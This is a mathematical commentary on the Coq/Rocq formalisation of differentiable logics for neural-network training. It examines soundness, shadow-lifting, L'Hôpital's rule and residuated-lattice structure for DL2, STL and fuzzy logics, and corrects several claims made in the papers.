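The definition of soundness requires a value for the constant True. In STL the natural choice is +∞, the top of the range, with −∞ for False. A comparison x ≤ y has the value y − x, which is always finite, and the STL "and", "or" and "not" of finite values are also finite, so no formula without True or False has the value +∞ or −∞. The statement "if a formula has the value +∞, then it is true" is provable but vacuous, because it covers none of the formulas that anyone would train on.

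The fuzzy logics avoid this because ordinary formulas reach the ends of their range. For example, 3 = 3 has the value 1. In DL2, ordinary formulas reach the top value 0 but not −∞, so only the half of the definition about False would be vacuous.

Ślusarz and colleagues noticed the problem in 2023. They considered a new rule that would give a comparison the value +∞ if it holds and −∞ otherwise. The theorem would then cover ordinary formulas, but they object that the rule sacrifices continuity and smoothness, which they regard as key properties of STL's design.

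### Zero is its own negation

The other approach is to use the sign. Varnai and Dimarogonas intended a value of 0 or more to mean that the formula holds, and a negative value to mean that it fails. Affeldt and colleagues show that this reading does not work with negation. STL gives x = y the value −|x − y|, so 3 = 3 has the value 0. Its negation has the value −0 = 0, so both count as true.

The conflict arises only at 0, since negation flips the sign of every other number. But true equations always have the value 0 in STL, so the conflict affects all of them. It affects ≤ only in ties such as 5 ≤ 5.

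Ties are not rare in robustness training. Suppose someone writes "if P then S" as "(not P) or S", with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2. If the input lies exactly 0.1 from x̂ and the output moves by 0.5, the premise and its negation both have the value 0, and the conclusion has the value −0.3. The STL "or" of 0 and −0.3 is 0, so the requirement counts as true although the network violates it. Points exactly on the boundary of the ε-region are common in projected gradient descent, because projection moves every point that has left the region back to its boundary.

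Counting 0 as false would make 3 = 3 false. Affeldt and colleagues also considered removing 0 from the range, but the value of x = 3 would then have to jump from negative to positive when x reaches 3. They rejected this option because it complicates the comparisons and creates a point with no derivative, which would damage shadow-lifting, the requirement that improving one conjunct improves the whole conjunction.

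### The theorem for STL without negation

The solution they adopted keeps 0 as a true value and gives up negation. They define a predicate `is_stl` that takes a Boolean b and a number x. For b = True, it requires x ≥ 0, and for b = False, it requires x < 0. The theorem, `stl_soundness`, covers every formula e whose type carries the flag for "no negation":

if `is_stl b` holds for the STL value of e, then the Boolean value of e is b.

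Every real number is either at least 0 or below 0, so one half of the theorem applies to every formula. A true formula cannot have a negative value, because the second half would then make it false. A formula in this fragment therefore has a value of 0 or more exactly when it is true, so the theorem gives both soundness and completeness. For the fuzzy logics, the theorem does not determine whether a formula with a value strictly between 0 and 1 is true.

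The proof is again an induction, and Affeldt and colleagues single out "and" and "or" as its most interesting cases. By one of their inversion lemmas, if the conjunction of a list of formulas has a value of 0 or more, so does every formula in the list. This holds because an STL conjunction always has the sign of its lowest conjunct, so one negative conjunct makes the whole conjunction negative. A plain weighted average lacks this property, as the earlier example with −1 and 10 showed. The complicated case for negative minima is therefore needed for soundness as well as for good gradients.

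The proof also needs three facts: a conjunction with a negative value has a conjunct with a negative value, a disjunction with a value of 0 or more has a disjunct with a value of 0 or more, and a disjunction with a negative value has only disjuncts with negative values. The definition of "or" uses minus signs, but they don't break the proof because they apply to values and don't introduce ¬ into the formula. For example, the "or" of 0 and −1 is 0, which correctly counts as true.

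Affeldt and colleagues call this the first proof of soundness for any fragment of STL and write that STL came without a soundness statement. But Varnai and Dimarogonas had called the same property soundness.

They also say that the fragment already covers ε-δ-robustness. This applies only to the conclusion, "the output moves by at most δ", because the full implication, "(not P) or S", contains a negation. They suggest an "approximate 0" as a way to bring negation back.

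### Values for True and False

The common syntax contains the constants True and False, so the soundness theorems for DL2 and STL must cover them. They must do so for both the infinite values and the finite substitutes, which are −1 for False in both logics and 1 for True in STL. Affeldt and colleagues describe the finite values as arbitrary choices that satisfy the properties they study. STL would remain sound with any non-negative number for True and any negative number for False.

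The choice of constant does affect the size of a loss. In STL with ν = 1, adding "and True" to a formula with the value 5 lowers it to about 1.07, because the constant is now the lowest value in the list and dominates the average. The result is still positive, as the theorem requires. DL2's −1 for False works better than its description suggests, because "False or e" has the value −(−1 · b) = b, where b is the value of e, so adding False to a disjunction leaves its value unchanged. With −∞, the result would be −∞ for every false e.

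Affeldt and colleagues remark that without the common syntax they could drop the constants from STL and keep the main results.

### The 2023 verdict on STL

Ślusarz and colleagues title one section "STL is neither sound nor complete" and list STL as unsound in their table of properties, while the 2024 table lists it as sound. Both results can be correct because they concern different questions.

In 2023, "true" meant a value of exactly +∞, soundness was judged against provability in LJ, and the language included negation and quantifiers. Ślusarz and colleagues had no example of a false formula with the value +∞. They objected that the original STL assigns no value to True, and that if True is given the value +∞, soundness can be proved but the theorem covers none of the ordinary comparisons. Their "no" therefore means that the theorem is not worth having. In 2024, "true" meant a value of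 0 or more, soundness was judged against Boolean truth, and the language had neither negation nor quantifiers.

The charge that STL is incomplete is correct under the 2023 definition, because LJ proves 3 ≤ 5 but STL gives it the value 2 instead of +∞. Ślusarz and colleagues add that STL lacks laws that LJ proves, such as the associativity of "and". This second argument no longer applies if only the sign of a value determines whether it means "true". For three conjuncts with the values 1, 2 and 3 and ν = 1, grouping the first two together gives about 1.62 and grouping the last two gives about 1.28, and both values are positive, so both mean "true".

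Affeldt and colleagues arrived at their soundness statement by trying several in Coq and seeing how each affected the proofs. They proved three for STL, including the vacuous one, which they left out of the paper.

### "Adequate relative to the Boolean Logic"

In the 2026 version, Affeldt and colleagues use "soundness" for their proof calculi, meaning that every derivable statement is correct in the logic's own values. They call a logic that agrees with Boolean truth "adequate relative to the Boolean Logic", which DL2 is and Łukasiewicz logic is not. Their new table of properties has no column for this property.

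The 2024 results do not carry over automatically, because the connectives have changed. In Gödel and product logic, negation now gives 1 if the value is 0, and 0 otherwise. Since 5 ≤ 3 has the value 0.75, the true formula ¬(5 ≤ 3) has the value 0, which means completely false. Negating again gives 1, so the false formula ¬¬(5 ≤ 3) counts as completely true. With this negation, Gödel and product logic are no longer sound with respect to Boolean truth.

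Łukasiewicz logic has moved in the opposite direction. Its ∧ and ∨ are now the minimum and maximum, and its negation is still 1 − a. With only these connectives, it is identical to the Gödel logic of 2024, which is sound. The counterexample to soundness now needs the additional "or", written ⊕, as in (3 ≤ 1) ⊕ (3 ≤ 1).

The claim about DL2 holds for the formulas covered in 2024 but not for those with the new implication, −max(a − b, 0). Take the formula

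((6 ≤ 5) ⇒ (7 ≤ 5)) ⇒ (6 ≤ 5).

The inner implication is true because its premise is false. The outer implication therefore has a true premise and a false conclusion, so the whole formula is false. In DL2, 6 ≤ 5 has the value −1 and 7 ≤ 5 has the value −2, so the inner implication has the value −max(−1 + 2, 0) = −1. Both sides of the outer implication then have the value −1, so the whole formula has the value 0, which means "true" in DL2.

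## Shadow-lifting: does improving one conjunct improve the whole?

A sound logic can still provide little useful signal for training. The Gödel logic of 2024 is sound, but its "and" is the minimum, so improving only one of two equally bad conjuncts does not lower the loss. This is the shadowing problem, and Varnai and Dimarogonas named the property that rules it out "shadow-lifting".

### The definition

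Let A be a logic's "and", written as a function of the conjuncts' values p₁, p₂ and so on. Suppose that all these values equal the same number p, and that p is not 0. The logic has shadow-lifting if, at every such point and for every conjunct i,

∂A / ∂pᵢ > 0.

The partial derivative ∂A/∂pᵢ is the rate at which the conjunction's value A changes when conjunct i changes and the others stay fixed. If it is 0.5, raising conjunct i by 0.01 raises A by about 0.005.

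Shadow-lifting applies only at points where all conjuncts are equal, because the minimum's shadowing is worst there. At (−1, −1), the minimum rises only if both values rise. At (−1, 2), raising the lower value, which is the one that needs to improve, is enough. A logic with shadow-lifting therefore avoids the worst case, but improving one conjunct at some other point may still fail to raise the whole.

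The exclusion of p = 0 is necessary for any continuous conjunction whose sign shows whether the formula holds. If one conjunct is positive and the other passes through 0, such a conjunction changes sign, so it must be 0 at that point. Raising one conjunct alone from (0, 0) therefore has no effect. In STL with two conjuncts and ν = 1, the slope at (0, 0) is 0 when one conjunct rises and about 0.83 when it falls.

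Affeldt and colleagues state a slightly different condition, which sets only the *other* conjuncts to p and leaves pᵢ free. Read literally, it would require a positive slope even where the conjuncts are unequal, and STL would fail it. Their Coq definition removes the ambiguity by taking the derivative at `const_mx p`, a vector with p in every position.

### DL2 and product logic

DL2 adds up its conjuncts, so the slope with respect to each one is 1, whatever their values. The Coq proof only requires differentiating a sum.

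Product logic multiplies its conjuncts. With M + 1 conjuncts, the partial derivative of the product with respect to any one of them is the product of the other M, which is p^M when they all equal p. This is positive for every p above 0, so product logic also has shadow-lifting.

A positive slope can still be too small to help. In product logic, if ten conjuncts are worth 0.5 each, the slope for each one is 0.5⁹, or about 0.002. If the "for every position" in a 784-pixel formula becomes a conjunction of 784 parts worth 0.9 each, the slope is about 10^(−36). The slopes are smallest where the conjuncts are furthest from true, and the definition of shadow-lifting sets no lower limit on them.

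Shadow-lifting also covers only the connective, not the comparisons it joins. In the fuzzy logics, x ≤ −1 has the value 0 for every x above 1, so a small change in x doesn't affect it. If a requirement joins several such comparisons, its gradient is zero in product logic too, and the theorem doesn't apply because p = 0.

In the 2026 version, Affeldt and colleagues prove shadow-lifting for ⊙, the old product or sum. The symbol ∧ there means the minimum, which does not have this property.

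### Gödel, Łukasiewicz and Yager logic

In Gödel logic, if two conjuncts are both 0.4 and one rises, their minimum stays at 0.4, so the slope in that direction is 0. If one falls, the minimum falls by the same amount, so the slope is 1. A derivative exists only where the slopes in both directions agree, so Gödel logic has no partial derivative wherever the two conjuncts are equal.

Łukasiewicz logic fails for a different reason. At (0.4, 0.4) its conjunction is 0 and stays 0 nearby, so the derivative exists but equals 0. The DL2 paper's example shows the same behavior at (0.2, 0.2). Suppose two outputs must both be at most 1 and both are 4. Each comparison has the value 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. Lowering one output to 3 raises its comparison to 0.5, but the conjunction is still 0. At (0.8, 0.8), the conjunction is 0.6 and its slope is 1 in each input.

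Yager logic behaves similarly. With exponent 2 and two equal conjuncts, it is flat when both are below about 0.29, and above that its slope is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. The table gives the slope of each fuzzy conjunction when two conjuncts are equal. Where it lists two numbers, the first is for a rise in one conjunct and the second for a fall.

| Logic | Both at 0.2 | Both at 0.4 | Both at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
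| Gödel | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Yager, exponent 2 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Product | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The flat region grows with the number of conjuncts. For 784 equal conjuncts, Łukasiewicz conjunction has a nonzero slope only if each conjunct is above 783/784, or about 0.9987. For Yager conjunction with exponent 2, the threshold is 1 − 1/28, or about 0.964. So with this many conjuncts, both logics have shadow-lifting only when the conjuncts are already nearly satisfied.

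Affeldt and colleagues attribute all three failures to the use of the minimum or maximum for "and", which makes the logics not differentiable everywhere. This explains the failure of Gödel logic but not that of Łukasiewicz logic at (0.4, 0.4), where the derivative exists. STL also has shadow-lifting without being differentiable everywhere. Its formula contains a minimum, and at the values 1, 1 and 5 with ν = 1, the slope is about 0.51 when one of the two lowest conjuncts is raised and about 0.66 when it is lowered. Shadow-lifting depends only on the points where all conjuncts are equal. The three negative results are correct, but the 2026 paper states that they rest on pen-and-paper arguments.

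### The slope of the STL conjunction

Let M conjuncts have the value p and one have the value p + h, and let A be their STL conjunction. The STL conjunction of equal values is that value, so A = p when h = 0, and the slope is the limit of (A − p)/h as h goes to 0. STL uses different formulas when the lowest value is positive and when it is negative, and h can approach 0 from above or below, so there are four limits.

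When p is positive, STL's "and" is a weighted average of the conjuncts. All of them equal p except one, which differs from p by h, so the average A differs from p by h times that conjunct's share of the total weight. Hence (A − p)/h equals that share. As h goes to 0 from either side, all M + 1 weights approach 1, so the share approaches 1/(M + 1).

**Negative p, h above 0.** The lowest value is still p, and the relative distance of the raised conjunct from it is h/p. The formula for a negative minimum gives

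A = (M·p + p·e^(h/p)·e^(νh/p)) / (M + e^(νh/p)).

Subtracting p and dividing by h leaves two factors:

(A − p)/h = [e^(νh/p) / (M + e^(νh/p))] · [(e^(h/p) − 1) / (h/p)].

The first factor approaches 1/(M + 1). The second has the form (eˣ − 1)/x, which approaches 1 as x goes to 0, because the slope of the exponential function at 0 is 1. The product therefore approaches 1/(M + 1).

**Negative p, h below 0.** This case is harder, because the lowered conjunct is now the minimum, p + h, and the minimum appears in every term. The relative distance of the other conjuncts from it is t = −h/(p + h), so

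A = (p + h) · (1 + M·e^t·e^(νt)) / (1 + M·e^(νt)).

After the same subtraction and division,

(A − p)/h = 1 − [M·e^(νt) / (1 + M·e^(νt))] · [(e^t − 1)/t].

As h goes to 0, so does t. The first bracket approaches M/(M + 1), the second approaches 1, and the result is again 1/(M + 1).

When two conjuncts both equal −1 and ν = 1, raising one to −0.9 raises the conjunction to about −0.955, and lowering one to −1.1 lowers the conjunction to about −1.054. Both changes are about half the 0.1 change in the conjunct, as the formula predicts.

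Varnai and Dimarogonas show that no other value is possible. If a conjunction returns p when every conjunct equals p, then raising every conjunct by a small amount must raise the whole by the same amount. If the conjunction is also smooth at that point, its partial derivatives there must sum to 1, and if the order of the conjuncts doesn't matter, they must be equal. With M + 1 conjuncts, each is therefore 1/(M + 1). The argument does not apply to DL2 or product logic, where "p and p" does not have the value p.

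Affeldt and colleagues prove in Rocq that STL's conjunction tends to the minimum as ν grows, so STL∞ fails shadow-lifting in the same way as Gödel logic. For every finite ν, the slope where all conjuncts are equal stays at 1/(M + 1), but it applies over a shorter distance as ν grows. If two conjuncts both equal 1, raising one of them alone can lift the conjunction by at most about 0.28/ν. For ν = 1, the maximum comes when the raised conjunct reaches about 2.28. For ν = 100, it comes at about 1.013, and the gain is less than 0.003. A user who sets ν high to approximate the minimum therefore still has shadow-lifting but loses nearly all of its benefit.

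### Where L'Hôpital's rule enters

L'Hôpital's rule applies to a fraction whose top and bottom both go to 0. Under suitable conditions, such a fraction has the same limit as the fraction formed from their derivatives. Affeldt and colleagues use it for negative p and h below 0. They split (A − p)/h into a sum of two fractions. One of them tends to 1/(M + 1) directly. The other is

(M·(p + h)·e^(−h/(p+h)) − M·p) / (h·(M + e^(νh/(p+h)))),

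in which the top and the bottom both go to 0. The derivative of the top is M·e^(−h/(p+h))·h/(p + h), which goes to 0, and the derivative of the bottom goes to M + 1. The fraction therefore tends to 0, and the sum to 1/(M + 1).

They criticise the original STL proof for not acknowledging that it needs this rule. The criticism goes too far, because the rule is just one convenient way to organise the proof. The calculation in the previous subsection reaches the same limit using only the slope of the exponential function at 0, which Varnai and Dimarogonas also use.

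### Which half of the proof was missing

Affeldt and colleagues write, and repeat in 2026, that Varnai and Dimarogonas sketched the case of a positive minimum and did not treat the negative one. But in the preprint of the STL paper, Varnai and Dimarogonas write that, for lack of space, their proof covers only a negative minimum, and that the positive case "follows the same pattern". Their calculation uses the exponentials from the formula for negative values.

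Varnai and Dimarogonas leave a gap in their proof for a negative minimum. They calculate the limit from above in full, but for the limit from below they only write down the starting expression and assert that the same steps lead to 1/M, where M is the number of conjuncts. The same steps do not quite work, because the changed conjunct has become the minimum. Their expression also divides by the size of the change instead of the change itself, which is negative, so its limit is −1/M.

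The printed Coq paper supplies this missing limit, so its main calculation is new even though its account of the gap is wrong. The positive case is the easier of the parts that the STL paper left out, because the only fact it needs about limits of exponentials is their continuity. The new calculation has a misprint in the limit from above, where the first line lacks a factor p in the numerator and a ν in an exponent of the denominator. The next line is correct.

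### What MathComp-Analysis lacked

Affeldt and colleagues had to define partial derivatives before they could state the property in Coq. Their definition takes a vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere, adds h times this vector to the point a, and takes the limit of

(f(a + h·eᵢ) − f(a)) / h

as h goes to 0 without being 0, where eᵢ stands for that vector. The limit is two-sided, so each proof has to cover both directions.

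They then proved L'Hôpital's rule from Cauchy's mean value theorem. For two functions f and g that are continuous from a to b and differentiable in between, with g′ never 0 there, that theorem provides a point c between a and b with

f′(c)/g′(c) = (f(b) − f(a)) / (g(b) − g(a)).

The ordinary mean value theorem, which the library already contained, is the special case g(x) = x.

To prove the rule, suppose f′/g′ tends to l as x approaches a from the right, and choose any number r above l. Close enough to a, f′/g′ stays below r. By Cauchy's mean value theorem, (f(x) − f(y))/(g(x) − g(y)) is then also below r for any two points x < y in that region. As x approaches a, f(x) and g(x) go to 0, and this gives f(y)/g(y) ≤ r. The same argument with a number below l bounds the ratio from the other side, so f/g tends to l.

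The 2026 paper describes a difficulty in the last step, which divides by g(y) and so needs g(y) ≠ 0. This would follow if g(a) were 0, because g(y) = 0 would then make the derivative of g 0 somewhere between a and y, which the assumptions forbid. But the theorem assumes only that g(x) goes to 0 as x approaches a, so g(a) could be any number. Walter Rudin's textbook proof, which Affeldt and colleagues followed, relies on the unstated assumption that f(a) and g(a) are 0. The formal proof makes this step explicit by replacing f and g with copies that are 0 at a and agree with the originals everywhere else.

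The 2024 version of the rule avoided the problem by assuming f(a) = g(a) = 0, with f and g differentiable around a. The 2026 version needs only an open interval to one side of a and the two limits. Versions for the left-hand and two-sided limits follow from it. Affeldt and colleagues have not formalised the cases with infinite limits, which the STL proof does not need.

*The Logic of Differentiable Logics* calls the result "arguably mathematically straightforward", but the first formal proof of the STL limit was about ten times as long as the proofs for DL2 and product logic.

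### The sign of p in the formal statement

The Coq definition of shadow-lifting reads

`forall p, p > 0 -> forall i, ('d f '/d i) (const_mx p) > 0`,

where `'d f '/d i` is the partial derivative of f in position i. The definition on paper covers every p other than 0, but this one covers only positive p. The 2026 paper prints the same condition. Its effect differs from logic to logic.

Restricting p to positive values loses nothing for the fuzzy logics, because their truth values lie between 0 and 1. DL2's truth values are 0 or below, so the formal theorem about DL2 covers none of the values a DL2 formula can take in LDL. This gap is harmless in practice, because DL2 conjunction is a sum, whose slope is 1 everywhere, and the proof works for any p.

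For STL, the condition excludes every point at which all conjuncts fail, which is where the gradient matters most for training. It also makes the harder half of the proof unnecessary, because when all conjuncts are equal and positive, STL's "and" is the weighted average and the formula for a negative minimum is never used.

Affeldt and colleagues have a separate lemma, `shadowlifting_stl_and_lt0`, about the formula that STL uses when the minimum is negative. The "lt0" in its name stands for "less than 0", but the lemma as printed in 2024 also assumes p > 0. It therefore differentiates the formula at a positive point, where STL uses a different one. If the compiled lemma has the same condition, it is true but describes a case that never arises in STL.

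The conclusion still holds for negative p. In the two calculations for the negative-minimum formula, the sign of h alone determines which conjunct is lowest. The calculations require only that p is nonzero and |h| < |p|, so that h/p and −h/(p + h) exist and go to 0 with h. Both limits are therefore 1/(M + 1) for every nonzero p, and replacing `p > 0` with `p < 0` in the lemma would give the intended theorem.

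The general definition should require p to be a nonzero element of the logic's truth domain. If it covered every nonzero real number, product logic would fail it, because the slope p^M is negative when p is negative and M is odd. For example, two conjuncts worth −0.5 each give a slope of −0.5, although no formula of product logic has a negative value. Since all the logics share one Coq type for truth values, the definition would need the domain as an extra argument.

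### Conjuncts that are not equal

The definition of shadow-lifting requires the conjuncts to be equal, which they rarely are in training. Affeldt and colleagues suspect that this requirement can be dropped, but leave the question to future work. It clearly can be for DL2, whose slope is 1 at every point. In product logic, the slope for one conjunct is the product of the others, which is positive unless one of them is 0.

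STL does not have the stronger property. With ν = 1 and the first conjunct fixed at −1, the conjunction rises from −1 to a peak of about −0.83 as the second conjunct rises from −1 to about −0.12. It then falls, reaching about −0.90 when the second conjunct is 1 and approaching −1 as the second conjunct grows further. The STL loss is therefore higher when the second conjunct is true, at 1, than when it is false, at −0.12.

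The effect on training is fairly mild. At (−1, 1), the slope is about 0.82 for the first conjunct and about −0.07 for the second, so a gradient step mainly improves the violated requirement and slightly worsens the satisfied one.

Varnai and Dimarogonas knew about this and proved that it follows from their list of desired properties. Besides shadow-lifting, the list includes soundness, a conjunction that lies between the lowest and highest conjunct, scale-invariance (multiplying all conjuncts by a positive number multiplies the conjunction by the same number), and smoothness wherever the lowest conjunct is unique. Their argument has three steps:

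1. If one conjunct passes through 0 while the others are positive, the conjunction passes through 0 too. Since it cannot be lower than the lowest conjunct, the slope must be at most 1 on the negative side and at least 1 on the positive side. Smoothness then makes it exactly 1.
2. By scale-invariance, a conjunct just below 0 next to a moderate one is a scaled-down copy of −1 next to a huge one. The slope of 1 in the first situation therefore means that the conjunction of −1 and a huge value approaches −1.
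3. The conjunction of −1 and −1 is also −1. Shadow-lifting makes it rise as the second conjunct starts to grow, so it has to come down again later.

They see an advantage in the result, because a conjunction that rewards small improvements more than very large ones encourages all the conjuncts to rise roughly together. DL2 avoids the problem because the value of its conjunction need not lie between the values of the lowest and highest conjuncts.

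### "Or", smoothness and scale-invariance

Affeldt and colleagues also leave "or" to future work, since Varnai and Dimarogonas defined the property only for "and", but the slopes can be worked out by hand. For STL the slope at equal disjuncts is also 1/(M + 1), since the two sign changes in its "or" cancel. In DL2 it is |p|^M, where p is the value of each disjunct. This is positive whenever the disjuncts are violated but tiny for small violations. With two disjuncts worth −0.01 each, the slope is 0.01. Gödel's "or" is a maximum, so its slope is 1 when one disjunct rises and 0 when it falls, the reverse of its minimum for "and".

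Smoothness and scale-invariance, the other two analytic properties in the STL paper, have no formal proofs in either version of the Coq work. The talk by Affeldt and colleagues covers both properties, and lists DL2, Gödel logic and STL as scale-invariant and the other three logics as not. This is easy to confirm for DL2, which adds conjuncts, and product logic, which multiplies them, because doubling two conjuncts doubles their sum but quadruples their product.

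The smoothness verdicts are yes for DL2, product logic and STL, and no for the other three. The property tested is weak smoothness, which requires a conjunction to be continuous everywhere and its gradient to be continuous wherever a single conjunct is the lowest. By this definition, the verdict on Gödel logic is wrong. Its conjunction is the minimum, which near a point such as (0.3, 0.7) equals the first conjunct, so the gradient is constant there. Varnai and Dimarogonas had already marked the minimum as failing their own condition. Łukasiewicz logic does fail weak smoothness, since its conjunction has a kink at (0.3, 0.7), where the two values sum to 1.

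## Algebraic structure and proof calculi

The algebraic properties determine which rewritings of a formula preserve its value, while shadow-lifting concerns how the value responds when one part of the formula changes. For example, "A" and "A and A" state the same requirement, but in some of the logics they have different values and so produce different losses. A compiler such as Vehicle can safely rearrange a specification only by using rewritings that preserve its value.

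### Three laws for "and"

In 2024, Affeldt and colleagues tested whether conjunction is commutative (the order of its parts does not matter), associative (the grouping does not matter), and idempotent ("A and A" has the same value as A). Their results, along with those for shadow-lifting, are as follows.

| Logic | Commutative | Associative | Idempotent | Shadow-lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | yes | yes | yes | no |
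| Łukasiewicz | yes | yes | no | no |
| Yager | yes | yes | no | no |
| Product | yes | yes | no | yes |
| DL2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| STL | yes | no | yes | yes |

Most of the logics lack idempotence. A counterexample in a fuzzy logic needs a formula whose value is neither 0 nor 1, and the Rocq proof uses 1 = 2, which has the value 2/3. Its conjunction with itself has the value 1/3 in Łukasiewicz logic and 4/9 in product logic. In DL2 the value drops from −1 to −2, so a requirement written twice counts double in the loss. This double counting is harder to notice when two requirements overlap, as in "all ten outputs are at most 1" and "the first output is at most 1".

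STL's conjunction is not associative, so its value depends on how the conjuncts are grouped. With ν = 1, the conjunction of 1, 2 and 3 is 1.42 as a single list, but the two groupings gave 1.62 and 1.28. A language whose "and" takes two arguments therefore has to merge nested conjunctions into one list before it computes an STL loss.

### Idempotence, associativity and shadow-lifting cannot coexist

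None of the six logics has all three of these properties. Affeldt and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Varnai and Dimarogonas "have proven" that no logic can. In 2026 Affeldt and colleagues repeated this in their overview, but wrote in their conclusion that Varnai and Dimarogonas "conjectured" it. Varnai and Dimarogonas state it as a remark, not as a numbered proposition, and support it only with their earlier example of two sets that would have equal values if regrouping were allowed. They do not explain why shadow-lifting, which concerns a change in one conjunct, requires the two sets to have different values.

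A short proof exists if the conjunction is smooth where both conjuncts equal 1. Let s be the slope of "1 and x" at x = 1, and t the slope of "x and 1".

1. Idempotence means that raising both conjuncts from 1 to 1 + h raises the conjunction by h, so s + t = 1.
2. Associativity and idempotence together make "1 and (1 and x)" equal to "(1 and 1) and x", which is "1 and x". Comparing the slopes of the two sides gives s · s = s, so s is 0 or 1. The same argument applies to t.
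3. Since s and t add up to 1, one of them is 0, and shadow-lifting fails.

STL illustrates the conflict. Both of its slopes are 1/2, so "1 and 1.01" is about 1.005. Conjoining this result with another 1 gives about 1.0025, but associativity would require the value to stay the same.

Without smoothness, step 2 still forces the slope to be 1 if shadow-lifting holds, and continuity then leads to a contradiction. For any p, the values of "p and x" near x = p fill a small interval around p. Since joining p a second time changes nothing, "p and x" must equal x throughout that interval. Within a bounded range, infinitely many of these intervals exceed some fixed size, so two different numbers p and q lie in each other's intervals. Then "p and q" is q and "q and p" is p, which contradicts commutativity. This proves the claim for every continuous, commutative conjunction.

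Each logic therefore lacks at least one of idempotence, associativity and shadow-lifting. Gödel logic lacks shadow-lifting, STL lacks associativity, and product logic and DL2 lack idempotence. Łukasiewicz and Yager logic lack two of the three.

### Why one logic can need two kinds of "and"

Substructural logics, which drop some of the usual rules for handling assumptions, have two conjunctions, so there is no need to choose one. If two comparisons have the DL2 values −1 and −2, the conjunction ∧ returns the worse value, −2, while the conjunction ⊙ adds the violations and returns −3.

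A residuated lattice is an algebra that contains both. Affeldt and colleagues use it as the common structure for the logics in their 2026 version. It has three parts:

- ∧ and ∨ are commutative and associative, and they absorb each other, so that x ∧ (x ∨ y) = x and x ∨ (x ∧ y) = x. For truth values on a line, they are the minimum and the maximum.
- ⊙ is commutative and associative and has a unit, a value that leaves every other value unchanged when ⊙ joins the two.
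- ⇒ obeys the residuation law: x ⊙ y ≤ z holds exactly when y ≤ (x ⇒ z).

Affeldt and colleagues also require ∧ to distribute over ∨, as minimum always does over maximum. This brings the definition to ten axioms, R1 to R10.

Absorption makes ∧ idempotent, since x ∧ x = x ∧ (x ∨ (x ∧ x)) = x. By the result above, a continuous ∧ therefore cannot have shadow-lifting. To reward partial progress, a logic of this kind needs a ⊙ that differs from ∧.

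The residuation law also determines implication, because x ⇒ z must be the largest y for which x ⊙ y ≤ z. In product logic, ⊙ is multiplication on [0,1], so x ⇒ z is 1 if x ≤ z and z/x otherwise. In Łukasiewicz logic, it is min(1 − x + z, 1), and in Gödel logic, it is 1 if x ≤ z and z otherwise.

Setting z to "false" then gives a negation, x ⇒ ⊥. In Łukasiewicz logic this is 1 − x, but in Gödel and product logic it is 0 for every x above 0. This second negation, which replaced 1 − x in 2026, therefore follows from the algebra. It is also why double negation elimination fails in Gödel and product logic.

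### DL2 as a residuated lattice

DL2's truth values are 0 and below. Its ⊙ is addition, its unit is 0, and ∧ and ∨ are the minimum and maximum. The condition x + y ≤ z is the same as y ≤ z − x, and y cannot exceed 0, so the largest permitted y is

x ⇒ z = −max(x − z, 0).

For x = −1 and z = −3 this gives −max(−1 + 3, 0) = −2. The premise has a violation of 1 and the conclusion a violation of 3, and the implication has the difference as its violation. The residuation law says that y passes one test exactly when it passes the other:

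| y | x + y | Is x + y ≤ −3? | Is y ≤ −2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | −3.5 | yes | yes |
| −2 | −3 | yes | yes |
| −1.5 | −2.5 | no | no |

The residuation law holds for DL2 because no DL2 formula has a positive value, and a complete proof has to use this fact. The printed definition of a residuated lattice lets x, y and z be any real numbers, and the printed proof for DL2 covers only x = z and x > z. With these definitions, the law can fail when x < z. For example, if x = −3, y = 1 and z = −1, then x + y is −2, which is below z, but x → z is 0, which is below y.

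Algebraically, DL2 is product logic on a logarithmic scale, without the value 0. The function eˣ maps DL2's values to the numbers above 0 and up to 1. It turns sums into products, preserves the minimum and maximum, and turns DL2's implication into that of product logic. For example, two conjuncts worth about −0.69 each in DL2 add up to about −1.39, which corresponds to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in product logic.

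The change of scale matters for training because a product of 784 parts worth 0.9 each has a slope of 10^(−36), whereas the sum of their logarithms has a slope of 1. The logics also differ in how they value comparisons and in ⊕, the accumulating "or". DL2's ⊕ is the product of two violations, which eˣ does not turn into product logic's a + b − a · b.

### What STL becomes as ν grows

For finite ν, STL's conjunction is not associative, so it can be neither ∧ nor ⊙, which must both be associative. Affeldt and colleagues prove in Rocq that it tends to the minimum as ν goes to infinity, because the weights of all conjuncts above the minimum shrink to 0. Most of the formal work went into smaller limits and lemmas relating sums and minima. Affeldt and colleagues omit the corresponding proof for "or", which follows from STL's definition of "or" through two sign changes.

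As ν grows, the conjunction approaches the minimum faster when the conjuncts are further apart relative to the lowest one. At ν = 10, the conjunction of −1 and −2 is about −1.99, but that of −1 and −1.1 is about −1.07. The error in associativity also shrinks as ν grows. The two groupings of 1, 2 and 3 differ by 0.34 at ν = 1 and by less than 0.000003 at ν = 10, though no finite ν makes them equal.

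The limit, STL∞, uses the minimum for both ∧ and ⊙. Its unit must be +∞, and its implication from x to z is +∞ if x ≤ z and z otherwise. STL∞ is a residuated lattice with an idempotent ⊙, but it loses shadow-lifting and its implication is discontinuous. For example, if the premise has value 0.5, the implication is +∞ when the conclusion is 0.5 and 0.49 when the conclusion is 0.49. Affeldt and colleagues describe ν as a possible "switch between the discrete and continuous worlds".

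### The 2026 comparison

The next table gives the 2026 results. "Dual" means that ⊕ is associative, ¬(x ⊙ y) = ¬x ⊕ ¬y, and ¬(x ⊕ y) = ¬x ⊙ ¬y.

| Logic | Residuated lattice | ¬x equals x ⇒ ⊥ | ¬¬x = x | ⊕ is dual to ⊙ | ⊙ idempotent | Shadow-lifting | Sound calculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Łukasiewicz | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
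| Yager | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | unknown |
| Product | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| DL2 | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| STL, finite ν | no | no | yes | has no ⊙ | has no ⊙ | yes | none proposed |
| STL∞ | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

The table's "yes" for Yager's dual does not fit the definitions as printed. With exponent 2 and x = y = 0.5, ¬(x ⊙ y) is about 0.29, while ¬x ⊕ ¬y is about 0.19. The printed ⊕ goes with the old negation, 1 − x, but the table uses the new one. If the Rocq code proves the law, it must define one of these operations differently.

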